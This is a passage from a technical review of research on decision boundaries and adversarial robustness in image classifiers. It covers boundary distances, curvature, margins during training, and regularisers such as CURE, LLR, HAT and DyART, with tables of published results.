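Each entry is the number of test images, out of 100, that are further from the boundary than the distance on the left. The median distance in the first direction is just above 0.1 for the normal network and between 0.5 and 1 for the robust network. However, 28 of the 100 images are still within 0.5 of the robust network's boundary, even though that network was trained with a budget of 0.5.

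The distance to the boundary grows slowly from one direction to the next. Even in the tenth direction, the normal network's boundary is within 0.5 of every image. Along random directions between the axes, the average distance also increases smoothly with the dimension of the subspace, mostly over the first few dimensions. This suggests that adversarial examples don't occupy isolated points or thin spikes, because most random directions would miss such regions. Occasionally, though, the boundary is much further away between two axes than along either of them.

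To compare how even the distances to the boundary are, the group divided the largest distance in a subspace by the largest distance along its axes. This ratio was consistently smaller for the robust network, so its boundary, although further away, is at a more even distance within the subspace.

The perturbations became visible to people at about the 20th direction for the robust network and beyond the 50th for the normal one. But size alone doesn't determine visibility. In one example from the robust network, a ship with a perturbation of length 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse with a slightly larger one, of length 1.2, still clearly looked like a horse.

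### What the distances leave open

The measured distances are upper bounds, so they can show that a boundary is close but not that it is far away. The normal network's boundary certainly lies within 0.5 of all 100 images, because the search found wrongly labelled inputs there. The robust network's larger distances are less certain. If its boundary is harder to find, a better search would reduce the difference between the two networks' distances. The search is also greedy, since each direction depends on those before it, so another set of 50 directions could have smaller distances overall.

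The measurements in random directions are also biased because Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points with colour values in the permitted range. In some subspaces, this excluded up to 60% of the directions for the normal network and up to 40% for the robust one. Distant boundary points are more likely to fall outside the range, so the remaining measurements probably understate the distance to the boundary in a typical direction.

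The sample of 100 images is enough to show a large average difference but gives little information about rare cases. If one image in 100 had an unusual boundary, a random sample of this size would contain no such image 37% of the time. The sample also excludes images that the networks misclassify. Each CIFAR-10 network came from a single training run, although five runs on MNIST gave similar results. The 50 directions span less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions.

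### Margins during training

The small margins of normal networks develop during training. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues measured margins after every pass through the training data. They used DeepFool, which approximates the network by a linear classifier, steps towards the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The distances it finds are also upper bounds on the true margins.

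The main example was a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. With normal training, the average margin rose sharply after the first pass through the data, then declined over the rest of the 40 passes. Margins were similar for training and test images and kept shrinking even when accuracy was barely improving.

Mickisch and colleagues then replaced half of every training batch with PGD adversarial examples. The average margin stayed much higher than in normal training, and it declined later and only slightly. On MNIST, it increased a little and ended nearly twice as large as in normal training. The attack used the l∞ norm, but the l2 margins grew as well.

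Overfitting doesn't easily explain the decline in margin, because test error was falling at the same time. The decline isn't inevitable for this architecture either, since adversarial training largely prevented it. Limited capacity could still be a cause, because a network may be able to keep a large margin only by giving up some accuracy.

Misclassified images were closer to the boundary on average than correctly classified ones, and their margins shrank under both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training moves the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them. Once the boundary has passed an image, the image is classified correctly but still has a small margin, which lowers the average for correctly classified images. This explains only part of the decline, because the margins of correctly classified images also shrank more generally.

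The paper's evidence on how margins develop comes from two datasets simpler than CIFAR-10. The abstract mentions CIFAR-10, but the paper leaves those results for a future version.

### Random directions can tell a different story

A decision boundary can move away from an image in the nearest direction while coming closer in most others. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, looked at both the nearest direction and others. They used the network designs of Mądry and colleagues, with a normally trained and an adversarially trained version for each dataset. From every CIFAR-10 image, they moved along 1,000 random directions and checked the predicted label at regular steps. For MNIST, they used 784 directions, forwards and backwards.

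On CIFAR-10, the robust network's boundary was further away in these random directions. On MNIST it was closer. Yet the smallest successful perturbations in the same paper were larger for the robust network on both datasets. Converted to l2 distance with colour values between 0 and 1, the averages were:

| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
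| MNIST | 2.05 | 2.46 |

So adversarial training on MNIST increased the distance in the worst direction by about 20%, while making the network less tolerant of random noise.

After perturbing an image in a random direction, He and colleagues clipped its colour values to the permitted range, which changes the direction of the perturbation. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no two directions were still exactly at right angles. The directions therefore cover the space less evenly than it appears. But this affects normal and robust networks alike, so it doesn't by itself explain why MNIST shows the opposite result.

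### How much flatter the boundary becomes

The boundary's curvature is difficult to compute for standard networks because they use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. This makes the boundary a set of flat pieces that meet at creases, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained versions with ELU units, which bend smoothly for negative values, and report that this hardly affected accuracy.

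Curvature was measured near 50 test images, at boundary points in ten directions per image, and on the boundary between pairs of test images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places, but more so near the images. This agrees with the perimeter penalty, which acts only near data.

The average of the principal curvatures can be misleading because positive and negative values cancel. For example, a saddle with principal curvatures of 1 and −1 has an average curvature of zero. Every boundary point in the experiment had both positive and negative curvatures, but the individual values were also closer to zero in the robust network.

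To find out where the boundary bends, the group restricted the shape operator s to smaller subspaces. The restricted operator is PsPᵀ, where the rows of the matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Curvature was much higher in the subspaces from the adversarial search than in random ones, where the two networks also differed less. This fits the 2018 finding that normal boundaries bend mainly in a few directions to which the network is vulnerable.

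The normal network's boundary also tended to have negative curvature close to the images. Some of this may come from how the points were chosen. At the boundary point nearest to an image, the boundary can't wrap around the image more tightly than a sphere centred on it, or another boundary point would be closer. Bulges towards the image have no such limit. Fawzi and colleagues also reported a negative bias, but the two papers define the sign differently, so the results may not describe the same shape.

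Some of the flattening could be due to scale. If a boundary keeps its shape but becomes five times as large, its curvature falls to a fifth. In He and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the nearest boundary was 4.6 times as far away after adversarial training, so a considerable drop in curvature would be unsurprising even if the shape stayed the same. Paiton and colleagues don't correct for this by multiplying curvature by distance, but their ratio of distances within a subspace doesn't depend on scale. The ratio is lower for the robust network, which suggests that the shape changes too.

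The sphere is also a useful test of the formulas, since every principal curvature of a sphere with radius r is 1/r. The new method reproduced this value almost exactly, while two older formulas had errors. The errors in the formula by Poole and colleagues (2016) are exactly what one extra zero among the curvatures would produce, which matters in ten dimensions but hardly at all in 3,072. The other formula, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, gave much larger errors. As printed, it is correct only if the gradient has length one, and the formula in the 2018 paper by Fawzi and colleagues has the same restriction. The earlier calculations may have scaled the gradient properly, so this casts some doubt on their values but does not refute them.

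The curvature results were similar for the larger WideResNet, but that check used only ten images and eight directions per image. The comparison also can't show whether a flatter boundary causes robustness or merely accompanies it. Experiments with curvature regularisation test this more directly.

### Which classes lie nearby

The 50 directions around an image often lead to several different classes. Paiton and colleagues counted the wrong labels they reached and summarised the counts for each original class by their entropy:

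entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the share of directions that lead to class c. Entropy is zero if all directions lead to one class, and reaches its maximum of 2.20 (with natural logarithms) if all nine other classes are equally common.

| Original class | ResNet-50, normal | ResNet-50, robust | WideResNet, normal | WideResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
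| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Average of all ten | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

In the ResNet-50, adversarial training increased the entropy for eight of the ten classes, all except bird and ship. If the logarithms are natural, the increase for cats is equivalent to going from about 4.8 equally common neighbours to about 7.2.

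Paiton and colleagues interpret the more even mixture as a sign that nearness in image space corresponds less to similarity of meaning. If the boundary reflected meaning, most directions from a cat photograph should lead to similar animals, such as dogs, and few to trucks or ships. In a more even mixture, more of the directions lead to dissimilar classes.

However, entropy measures only how evenly the labels are spread. If a network labelled every perturbed cat as a truck, the entropy would be zero, although the boundary would make little sense to people. Testing the interpretation would require a measure of how similar each pair of classes is. The perturbations themselves give it some support, because those for the robust network looked more meaningful. For example, some ships that it labelled as cars had gained wheel-like shapes.

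The pattern is also weaker in the WideResNet. Entropy rose for only six of its ten classes, and for cats it fell. Each value comes from ten images, and the 50 directions around one image aren't independent observations. Average entropy rose in both architectures, but the results for individual classes are too unstable to support conclusions about cats or deer.

### Why a flatter boundary can need a larger network

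Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs larger networks, even though a flatter boundary seems simpler. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones investigated this using the training images in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (2022). They measured a boundary's complexity by its number of flat pieces and asked at what perturbation budget a robust classifier needs more pieces than an ordinary accurate one.

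In 3,072 dimensions, a single flat boundary can normally separate one image from 3,072 others. For each CIFAR-10 training image, the group therefore took its 3,072 nearest neighbours from another class and considered their convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If a flat boundary has all the neighbours on one side, all their averages are on that side too. So if a perturbation within the budget can turn the image into one of these averages, and the classifier must still give it the original label, a single flat boundary can't separate the perturbed images from the neighbours.

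The smallest distance to such an average across all images and classes in CIFAR-10 was 0.578 in the l2 norm, while half the smallest distance between two training images of different classes is 1.375. A budget between these values can require a more complex boundary even though the balls around the images don't overlap. On MNIST, the distance to the nearest average was larger than half the distance between images, so the method gave no evidence that a more complex boundary is needed.

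The argument holds only if the original image's label is still correct for the average. Most of the CIFAR-10 averages closest to an image looked like heavily blurred versions of it, with no recognisable object. For such averages, a larger budget may force the classifier to learn a label that people wouldn't give. Kienitz and colleagues treat this as label noise and found that adding averages to the training set with the original image's label reduced test accuracy.

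They then tested 132 averages, each less than 1.375 from its original image, on 13 robust networks from RobustBench and on normally trained networks with the same architectures. In the four pairs of networks that the paper describes in detail, the robust networks gave 79% to 94% of the averages the same label as the original image, compared with 50% to 62% for the normal networks. The group concluded that the robust networks had learned more complex boundaries.

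This evidence is indirect because nobody counted the flat pieces of a boundary. The conclusion also requires the network to label the neighbours correctly. If it mislabels some of them, a flat boundary might still fit its predictions. The 132 points are also a tiny fraction of the 450,000 combinations of an image and another class in the dataset.

The budget is another reason these results don't contradict the curvature measurements. Paiton and colleagues' robust networks were trained with an l2 budget of 0.5, just below the threshold of 0.578. The common l∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes beyond that threshold, which an image reaches when about 340 of its 3,072 colour values change by the full amount.

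Low curvature and low complexity are different properties. A straight boundary with small ripples, each 0.5 units long and 0.01 units high from the centre line, has a curvature of about 1.6 at the crest of a ripple. If the ripples are instead broad waves, each 20 units long and 1 unit high, the curvature at a crest falls to about 0.1, but the boundary departs from a straight line by 100 times as much.

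The small bends in a normally trained network's decision boundary could be accidental, and a straight line might classify the same images equally well. A robust network's boundary may need large bends to stay far from the images on both sides, like the curved line in the drawing by Mądry and colleagues. Placing these bends correctly can take more network capacity, even though any short stretch of the boundary is flatter than in a normally trained network.

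## Training experiments that isolate causes

Researchers change one thing, such as the training images or a term in the loss, and train again to find out which differences between normal and robust networks produce the robustness. These experiments show that decision boundaries form along directions that help separate the training images, and disappear when those directions stop helping. They also show that making the loss more linear around each image produces most of the robustness that adversarial training does. The evidence that adversarial training makes some margins needlessly large is weaker. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2023.

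### Boundaries along useful directions

In photographs, nobody knows exactly which directions separate the classes. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, therefore started with synthetic data in 100 dimensions. The two classes differ along one direction, and the other 99 contain only random noise. The group trained a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 points, then measured margins with a version of DeepFool that could change an input only within a chosen set of directions. These are the median l2 margins, with those of a linear classifier for comparison:

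| Directions the search could use | Network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| The 99 noise directions | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| Three random noise directions | 102.0 | 193.0 |
| Three random directions out of all 100 | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The network's boundary is close in the useful direction and much further away in the others. The network is still somewhat sensitive to noise, since its margin in the noise directions is only a third of the linear classifier's. The last row shows that the choice of directions matters, because random directions usually contain a little of the useful one, which hides the difference in margin.

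For a linear classifier, the margin within a subspace S has a simple formula:

margin in S = |f(x)| / ‖w_S‖₂

Here w_S is the part of the weights that lies in S. If the weights are (2, −1), a point with a score of 1 has a margin of 0.5 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

### Margins by frequency

For real images, the group used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine, checkerboard-like detail. The margin in a frequency band is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted label when the change uses only patterns from that band.

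Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues plotted these margins as curves and did not report a number for each band. The table therefore gives the highest labelled value on each plot's vertical axis, which indicates the scale but is not a measured margin.

| Dataset and network | Margins with normal training | Axis, normal | Axis, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | Small at low frequencies, large at high | 50 | 300 |
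| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Fairly even | 5 | 60 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Small at low frequencies, large at high | 20 | 2,000 |

Adversarial training, with l2 budgets of 2, 1 and 3 respectively, increased the margins considerably on all three datasets, most of all at high frequencies. Some of the measured margins are meaningless for real images, because the search could leave the permitted range of colour values. With colour values between 0 and 1, no two ImageNet images are more than 388 apart.

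The pattern could come from the network's architecture rather than the images. To test this, the group swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins swapped too, though not exactly. On CIFAR-10, the swap was clear after adversarial training but hard to see after normal training, where the margins for the original images were already even across frequencies.

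A second intervention removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The network trained on these filtered images had very large margins at high frequencies, but it classified 89.67% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.03% for the original network. The original network classified only 27.45% of the filtered test images correctly, because it had boundaries at high frequencies and removing fine detail moved many images across them.

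Decision boundaries can also disappear and return during training. Another network, trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10, reached 57.29% accuracy on the high-frequency images. After 30 more epochs on the low-frequency images alone, that accuracy fell to 10.01%, which is chance level, and the network's high-frequency boundaries disappeared. Both returned when training resumed on the full mixture.

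These interventions are good evidence that features of the training images cause the small margins. When the images changed, the decision boundaries changed with them, even though the architecture and the basic training procedure stayed the same.

### How small shifts remove boundaries

Adversarial training also changes the images, but only slightly. A second synthetic dataset shows how a slight change can reorganise a boundary. The classes alternate along one direction in 12 clusters, 10 units apart. A small gap of adjustable size separates the classes along another direction. A network can classify the points with a boundary that weaves between the clusters or with one straight boundary through the gap.

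With the gap parameter below 0.2, the network used the clusters and made almost no use of the gap. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the straight boundary. All the networks classified every test point correctly, and the results did not depend on the random initialization. A shift of less than one unit along one direction therefore removed the boundaries that crossed the other direction.

The network learned the straight boundary even though a boundary that weaves between the clusters would have a margin of about 5. This suggests that adversarial training could work by making the small gap useless for classification. If an attack is strong enough to push points across that gap, the network has to rely on features that the attack can't reverse.

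On CIFAR-10, the training perturbations stayed concentrated at low frequencies, but the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that adversarial training keeps the network from using some useful features, including high-frequency ones that the perturbations barely change. This evidence is less direct than the filtering experiments, because nobody removed the low-frequency part of the perturbations to test whether the high-frequency margins would still grow.

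The high-frequency margins may also contribute less to robustness than their size suggests. In the linear example, suppose the second weight shrinks from −1 to −0.1 while the score stays at 1. The margin along the second axis rises from 1 to 10, but the overall margin rises only from 0.45 to 0.50. On ImageNet, high-frequency margins were already much larger than the training budget before adversarial training, so their further growth matters less for robustness than the smaller increase at low frequencies. CIFAR-10 is different because its high-frequency boundaries were close to the images before adversarial training.

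The group also replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions and briefly continued training a normal ResNet-18. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed far less near 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. Training on a perturbed image therefore pushes the boundary away from that image, but 100 images were not enough to make the network robust elsewhere.

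### Training for low curvature

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) examines whether low curvature causes robustness or is a by-product of it. The paper studies the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the image changes. This is different from the curvature of the decision boundary.

They first took a normally trained ResNet-18 and continued training it on adversarial examples for 20 passes through CIFAR-10. At 100 test images, they estimated the 3,072 eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Before the extra training, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Afterwards, the large ones were much smaller.

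Attacks on the two networks, with an l∞ budget of 4/255, fit this result. A single gradient step left the normal network with 38.0% accuracy, and 20 PGD steps reduced it to 0.2%. The adversarially trained network had 61.0% accuracy after the single step and 56.9% after 20 PGD steps. On a nearly straight surface, the first gradient already points close to the worst direction, so further steps strengthen the attack only slightly.

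A quadratic approximation of the loss shows why curvature can reduce the margin. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the label changes, its gradient has length g, and the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature ν. The distance to the boundary is then

r = (g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

Suppose the loss must rise by c = 1 to reach the threshold, and its gradient has size g = 1. The distance to the threshold is then 1 on a straight surface, 0.5 for a curvature of 4 and 0.25 for a curvature of 24. The distance shrinks because the loss climbs faster and faster on a curved surface. The alignment between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the alignment is imperfect, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance.

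The group then added a curvature penalty, called CURE, to the ordinary loss ℓ:

ℓ(x) + γ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the clean image.
2. Take the sign of each gradient value, and scale the result to length one to get z.
3. Move the image a distance h along z and compute the gradient again.
4. Penalise the squared difference between the two gradients, with weight γ.

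If the loss is straight along z, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. The group applied CURE to normally trained networks for 20 passes through the data, and tested them with 20 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255:

| Network and test images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
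| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without minimising the loss on adversarial examples. The network it produced had a curvature profile very similar to that of the adversarially trained network. This is much stronger evidence that curvature plays a causal role than a comparison of finished networks, though the remaining gap in robust accuracy suggests that curvature isn't the whole explanation.

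It also doesn't show that a flatter decision boundary is the cause, because the penalty acts on the loss rather than on the boundary. A linear classifier with two classes always has a flat boundary. The largest curvature of its loss is p(1 − p)‖w‖₂², where p is the confidence in the correct class. With weights (2, −1), this is about 0.98 at a point with a score of 1. Dividing the weights by ten reduces the curvature to about 0.012 but leaves the boundary and the margin unchanged. A network could therefore lower its loss curvature just by becoming less confident. CURE's ordinary loss term works against this, and the robust accuracy shows that the boundary did move.

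### Why a flat loss can mislead an attack

A "flat" loss surface can have low curvature or almost no slope. Low curvature makes gradient attacks more reliable, because the gradient at the image is a good guide to how the loss changes throughout the box around it. A very small slope can make the same attacks fail even when the decision boundary is close.

For example, multiplying the weights (2, −1) by 200 raises the score from 1 to 200. The loss is then about 10⁻⁸⁷ and the length of its gradient about 6 × 10⁻⁸⁵, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to zero. PGD on this loss has no direction to follow, so the network would look robust even though the boundary is still only 0.45 away.

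Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this problem by raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100, which lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also tried an attack that uses no gradients. It found fewer successful perturbations than PGD, leaving robust accuracy at 44.5%. Both results suggest that CURE's robustness is real.

### Local linearity and stronger attacks

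Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised departures from a straight line across the whole box. Their measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over δ in the box of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

The last two terms predict the loss at x + δ from its value and slope at x, so γ is the largest error in that prediction. (This γ is unrelated to the weight in CURE.) Anywhere in the box, the loss differs from the clean loss by at most the predicted change plus γ. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) therefore adds γ to the ordinary loss, along with the predicted change at the point where the error is largest.

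An experiment by Qin and colleagues on the number of search steps comes close to isolating the role of local linearity. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with one or two PGD steps per image produced a jagged loss, with a linearity error γ(ε, x) of around 10, and 0.0% robust accuracy. With four or more steps, the error fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. They then trained a network on the clean loss plus a penalty on the linearity error, using only two steps to search for the point where that error was largest. This network reached 44.5% robust accuracy, so two steps gave almost as much robustness as four or more PGD steps when the search maximised the linearity error instead of the loss.

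A straight loss is enough here partly because cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits. If the logits change substantially across the box, the cross-entropy usually bends, so keeping it straight also keeps the changes in the logits small. Qin and colleagues prove a version of this under a quadratic approximation. The experiments therefore can't fully separate the effect of low curvature from that of a gentle slope.

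The group also tested both regularisers with a stronger attack. It searches separately for a perturbation towards each wrong class, and follows differences between logits instead of cross-entropy, which avoids the vanishing gradient in the example above. These are the results for networks of one architecture that the group trained itself:

| Training | Clean | Ordinary strong attack | Attack on every class |
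|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

CURE and LLR each lost about two percentage points under the stronger attack, while adversarial training lost five. The originally published CURE network had lower robust accuracy, but that also fell only slightly, from 38.87% to 37.57%. So neither regulariser's robustness came mainly from gradient masking. These tests predate AutoAttack, so the figures aren't directly comparable with RobustBench scores.

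On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy with two search steps, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36 on the same hardware. But this evaluation used only 1,000 images and omitted the attack that targets each class, which was too slow with 1,000 classes. At 16/255, LLR was no more robust than adversarial training and had much lower clean accuracy.

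Later work supports the link between straight losses and robustness. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a linearity penalty to prevent the collapse that can occur when adversarial training takes only one search step. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares networks on 10,000 ImageNet images. Adversarial training and a penalty on the size of the gradient each reduced the loss's departure from linearity by a factor of about 100. The gradient penalty targets the slope, yet it also made the loss straighter, which again shows how hard it is to separate slope from straightness. Paiton and colleagues also measured flatter boundaries, which agrees with these results.

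### Margins larger than necessary

If adversarial training pushes the boundary further than the budget requires, it may sacrifice clean accuracy for nothing. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested this idea in *Reducing excessive margin to achieve a better accuracy vs. robustness trade-off* (2022). Their method, helper-based adversarial training or HAT, adds a term to TRADES that discourages excessive margins. *HALO* (2025) describes how it creates the extra training examples:

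1. Find an adversarial perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Double it to get the helper example, x + 2δ.
3. Ask a normally trained network to classify x + δ, and use its answer as the helper's label.

The robust network should keep the original label at x + δ. If the normal network gives x + δ a different label, the robust network should switch to that label by x + 2δ. With a budget of 8/255, the boundary along this direction should then lie between 8/255 and 16/255. A boundary at 30/255 would satisfy TRADES but not the helper term.

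According to *HALO*, HAT achieves a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than TRADES, with similar robust accuracy. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) added helper examples to other forms of adversarial training and also reported higher clean accuracy without a loss of robust accuracy. These results suggest that at least some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training can be avoided without reducing robustness.

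The HAT results don't prove that excess margin caused the loss of accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that more training images have excessive margins as the perturbation budget grows, but says only that this "might be the reason" for lower accuracy. HAT also does more than limit the margin, because its helper labels give the robust network information from a more accurate, normally trained one. Training with the same helper examples but labels from another source would help separate these effects.

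*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) combined HAT with a different way of varying the training images, which raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point and robust accuracy by about two. Since a helper constrains the boundary in only one direction from each image, HAT can't rule out blind spots in other directions. Researchers later looked for these in a helper-trained network.

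### Boundary movement during training

Adversarial training also moves the boundary closer to some of the images it is meant to protect. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this as the speed at which an image's margin changes. For l∞ margins, the speed is

speed = (rate at which φ rises at the nearest boundary point) / ‖∇φ‖₁

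Here φ is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so it is zero on the boundary. ∇φ is its gradient with respect to the colour values at the same boundary point. For example, if a weight update raises φ at that point by 0.02 and ‖∇φ‖₁ is 10, the margin grows by about 0.002, or half a colour step of 1/255.

The group applied one step of adversarial training to two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% robust accuracy. Among the correctly classified images in the training batch with margins below 8/255, the margin was shrinking for 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update had used those same images.

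Each measurement covers a single update on one batch, so later updates may restore many of the lost margins. To see whether the conflict matters, Xu and colleagues designed DyART, which penalises small margins directly. The penalty is exp(−αR)/α for a margin R up to a cut-off. Among the images closest to the boundary in the first network, DyART reduced the share with shrinking margins from 29.2% to 15.3%.

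A full training run on CIFAR-10 gave a much smaller improvement. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, DyART's accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.69%, compared with 53.20% for adversarial training and 54.28% for TRADES. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as that of adversarial training and 2.6 percentage points higher than that of TRADES. At 16/255, TRADES was slightly more robust than DyART.

Conflicting movements therefore don't appear to explain most of the remaining vulnerability. The small gain may not come from prioritising the smallest margins either. With the group's setting of α = 3 and colour values between 0 and 1, an image with a margin of 8/255 gets 91% of the weight of an image on the boundary, so DyART weights the vulnerable images almost equally.

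## Confidence along lines between images

Adversarial training directly controls a classifier's behavior in only a small part of the space between two photographs. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the balls around the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes cover 36% of the line between them, based on distances that Kienitz and colleagues measured. The share is smaller for pairs further apart. Plotting the classifier's confidence along such lines shows how it behaves outside the balls.

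In normally trained networks, confidence can drop sharply along the line between two inputs that have the same predicted class, although small corrections to the path avoid the drop. There is much less evidence on robust networks. All the experiments here date from 2017 to 2024.

### How to read a line probe

To probe a line, researchers mix two images, A and C, in changing proportions:

x(t) = (1 − t)·A + t·C

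At t = 0 the result is A, at t = 0.5 it looks like a double exposure of A and C, and at t = 1 it is C. The researchers then plot the confidence in one class, such as "cat", against t.

The line runs inside the 0.9 superlevel set for "cat" wherever the plot has a plateau above 0.9. Where the plot drops steeply, the line crosses closely packed confidence contours, but it crosses a decision boundary only if another class becomes more likely than "cat". With ten classes, "cat" can still be the most likely class after its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.3. In a valley, confidence falls and later recovers, so the line leaves the superlevel set and enters it again. The set can still be in one piece if it is curved like a horseshoe, because a straight line between the two ends passes outside it.

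The slope of the plot also depends on the angle at which the line crosses the boundary. If a line crosses a flat boundary at 60 degrees from the perpendicular, confidence takes twice the distance to fall by the same amount as it would along a perpendicular line. A drop in confidence midway between two images isn't necessarily a mistake, since people couldn't clearly label an even blend of a cat and a truck.

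A valley does prove that the logits aren't linear. The inverse of the confidence in class k is

1/p_k = Σ_c exp(z_c − z_k)

If the logits were linear, each exponent would change at a constant rate along the line, so the sum would be convex. It would therefore never exceed the larger of its values at the two ends, and the confidence would never fall below the lower of its values there.

### Boundary thickness

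Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, reduced the drop in confidence to a single number. They start from a training image with predicted class i and create an adversarial example that targets another class j, chosen at random. Along the segment between the two, they follow the confidence gap g = p_i − p_j, which is zero where the two classes tie. Boundary thickness is then

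thickness = average of (length of segment × share of it where α < g < β)

The group normally used a band from α = 0 to β = 0.75.

For example, a linear classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the point (1, 0) a score of 2. The nearest boundary point is (0.2, 0.4), at a distance of 0.89. The gap between the two class probabilities is 0.75 where the score is ln 7, or about 1.95. On the line from (1, 0) to the boundary, the band where the gap is below 0.75 therefore starts almost immediately and is 1.95/√5 ≈ 0.87 thick. If the weights are ten times as large, the boundary is still 0.89 away, but the band is only 0.087 thick, so confidence stays close to 1 for most of the way and falls sharply just before the boundary.

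Thickness can therefore increase because the boundary moves away or because the network becomes less confident. This matters for robust networks, which tend to be less confident even on real images.

The measure can also give the same value for one gentle crossing and several steep ones. If the gap falls evenly from 1 to −1 over a segment of length 1, it is in the band for a length of 0.375. If it falls to −1, climbs back to 1 and falls to −1 again, all evenly within the same length, the three crossings also total 0.375. Yang and colleagues chose adversarial examples as endpoints partly to avoid this problem, because an attack tends to find the nearest crossing.

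### Thickness and robustness

Yang and colleagues directly compared normal and adversarial training only on images with increased colour saturation. Earlier work had found that adversarially trained networks were more accurate on highly saturated images, and Yang and colleagues found that these networks also had thicker boundaries on such images. The paper plots the thickness values but does not list them.

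Most of the paper's results on adversarial training compare robust networks with one another. The group trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, changing one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, the penalty on large weights or the length of training. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test robust accuracy, which indicates less overfitting.

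The average margin did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones, even though robust accuracy depends on margins. But an average doesn't show how many images have a margin above ε, and the group only approximated the margins with l2 attacks, while the robustness tests used an l∞ budget. The result therefore favours thickness over this estimate of the margin, not over the margin itself.

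A thick boundary isn't enough to make a network robust. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, so it rewards confidence that changes gradually along the line between them. Without adversarial training, mixup produced thicker boundaries than ordinary training in every architecture the group tried. Yet a ResNet-18 trained with mixup had only 2.0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. A variant that also blends photographs with random noise thickened the boundary further and raised the accuracy to 11.7%. Both figures are far below the robust accuracy of the larger, adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

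Yang and colleagues also measured boundary thickness along lines between random training images of different classes, but only in networks without adversarial training. The values were much larger than along adversarial directions, which the group attributes to the lines crossing the boundary at an oblique angle.

One study of adversarially trained networks took random points on lines between 6,400 pairs of training images and measured the angle between each line and the gradient of the confidence gap. The two were more closely aligned in networks with thicker boundaries, so the lines crossed the contours of the confidence gap more directly in the more robust networks. The measurement didn't include a normally trained network or track how confidence changed along the lines.

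### The valley next to an adversarial example

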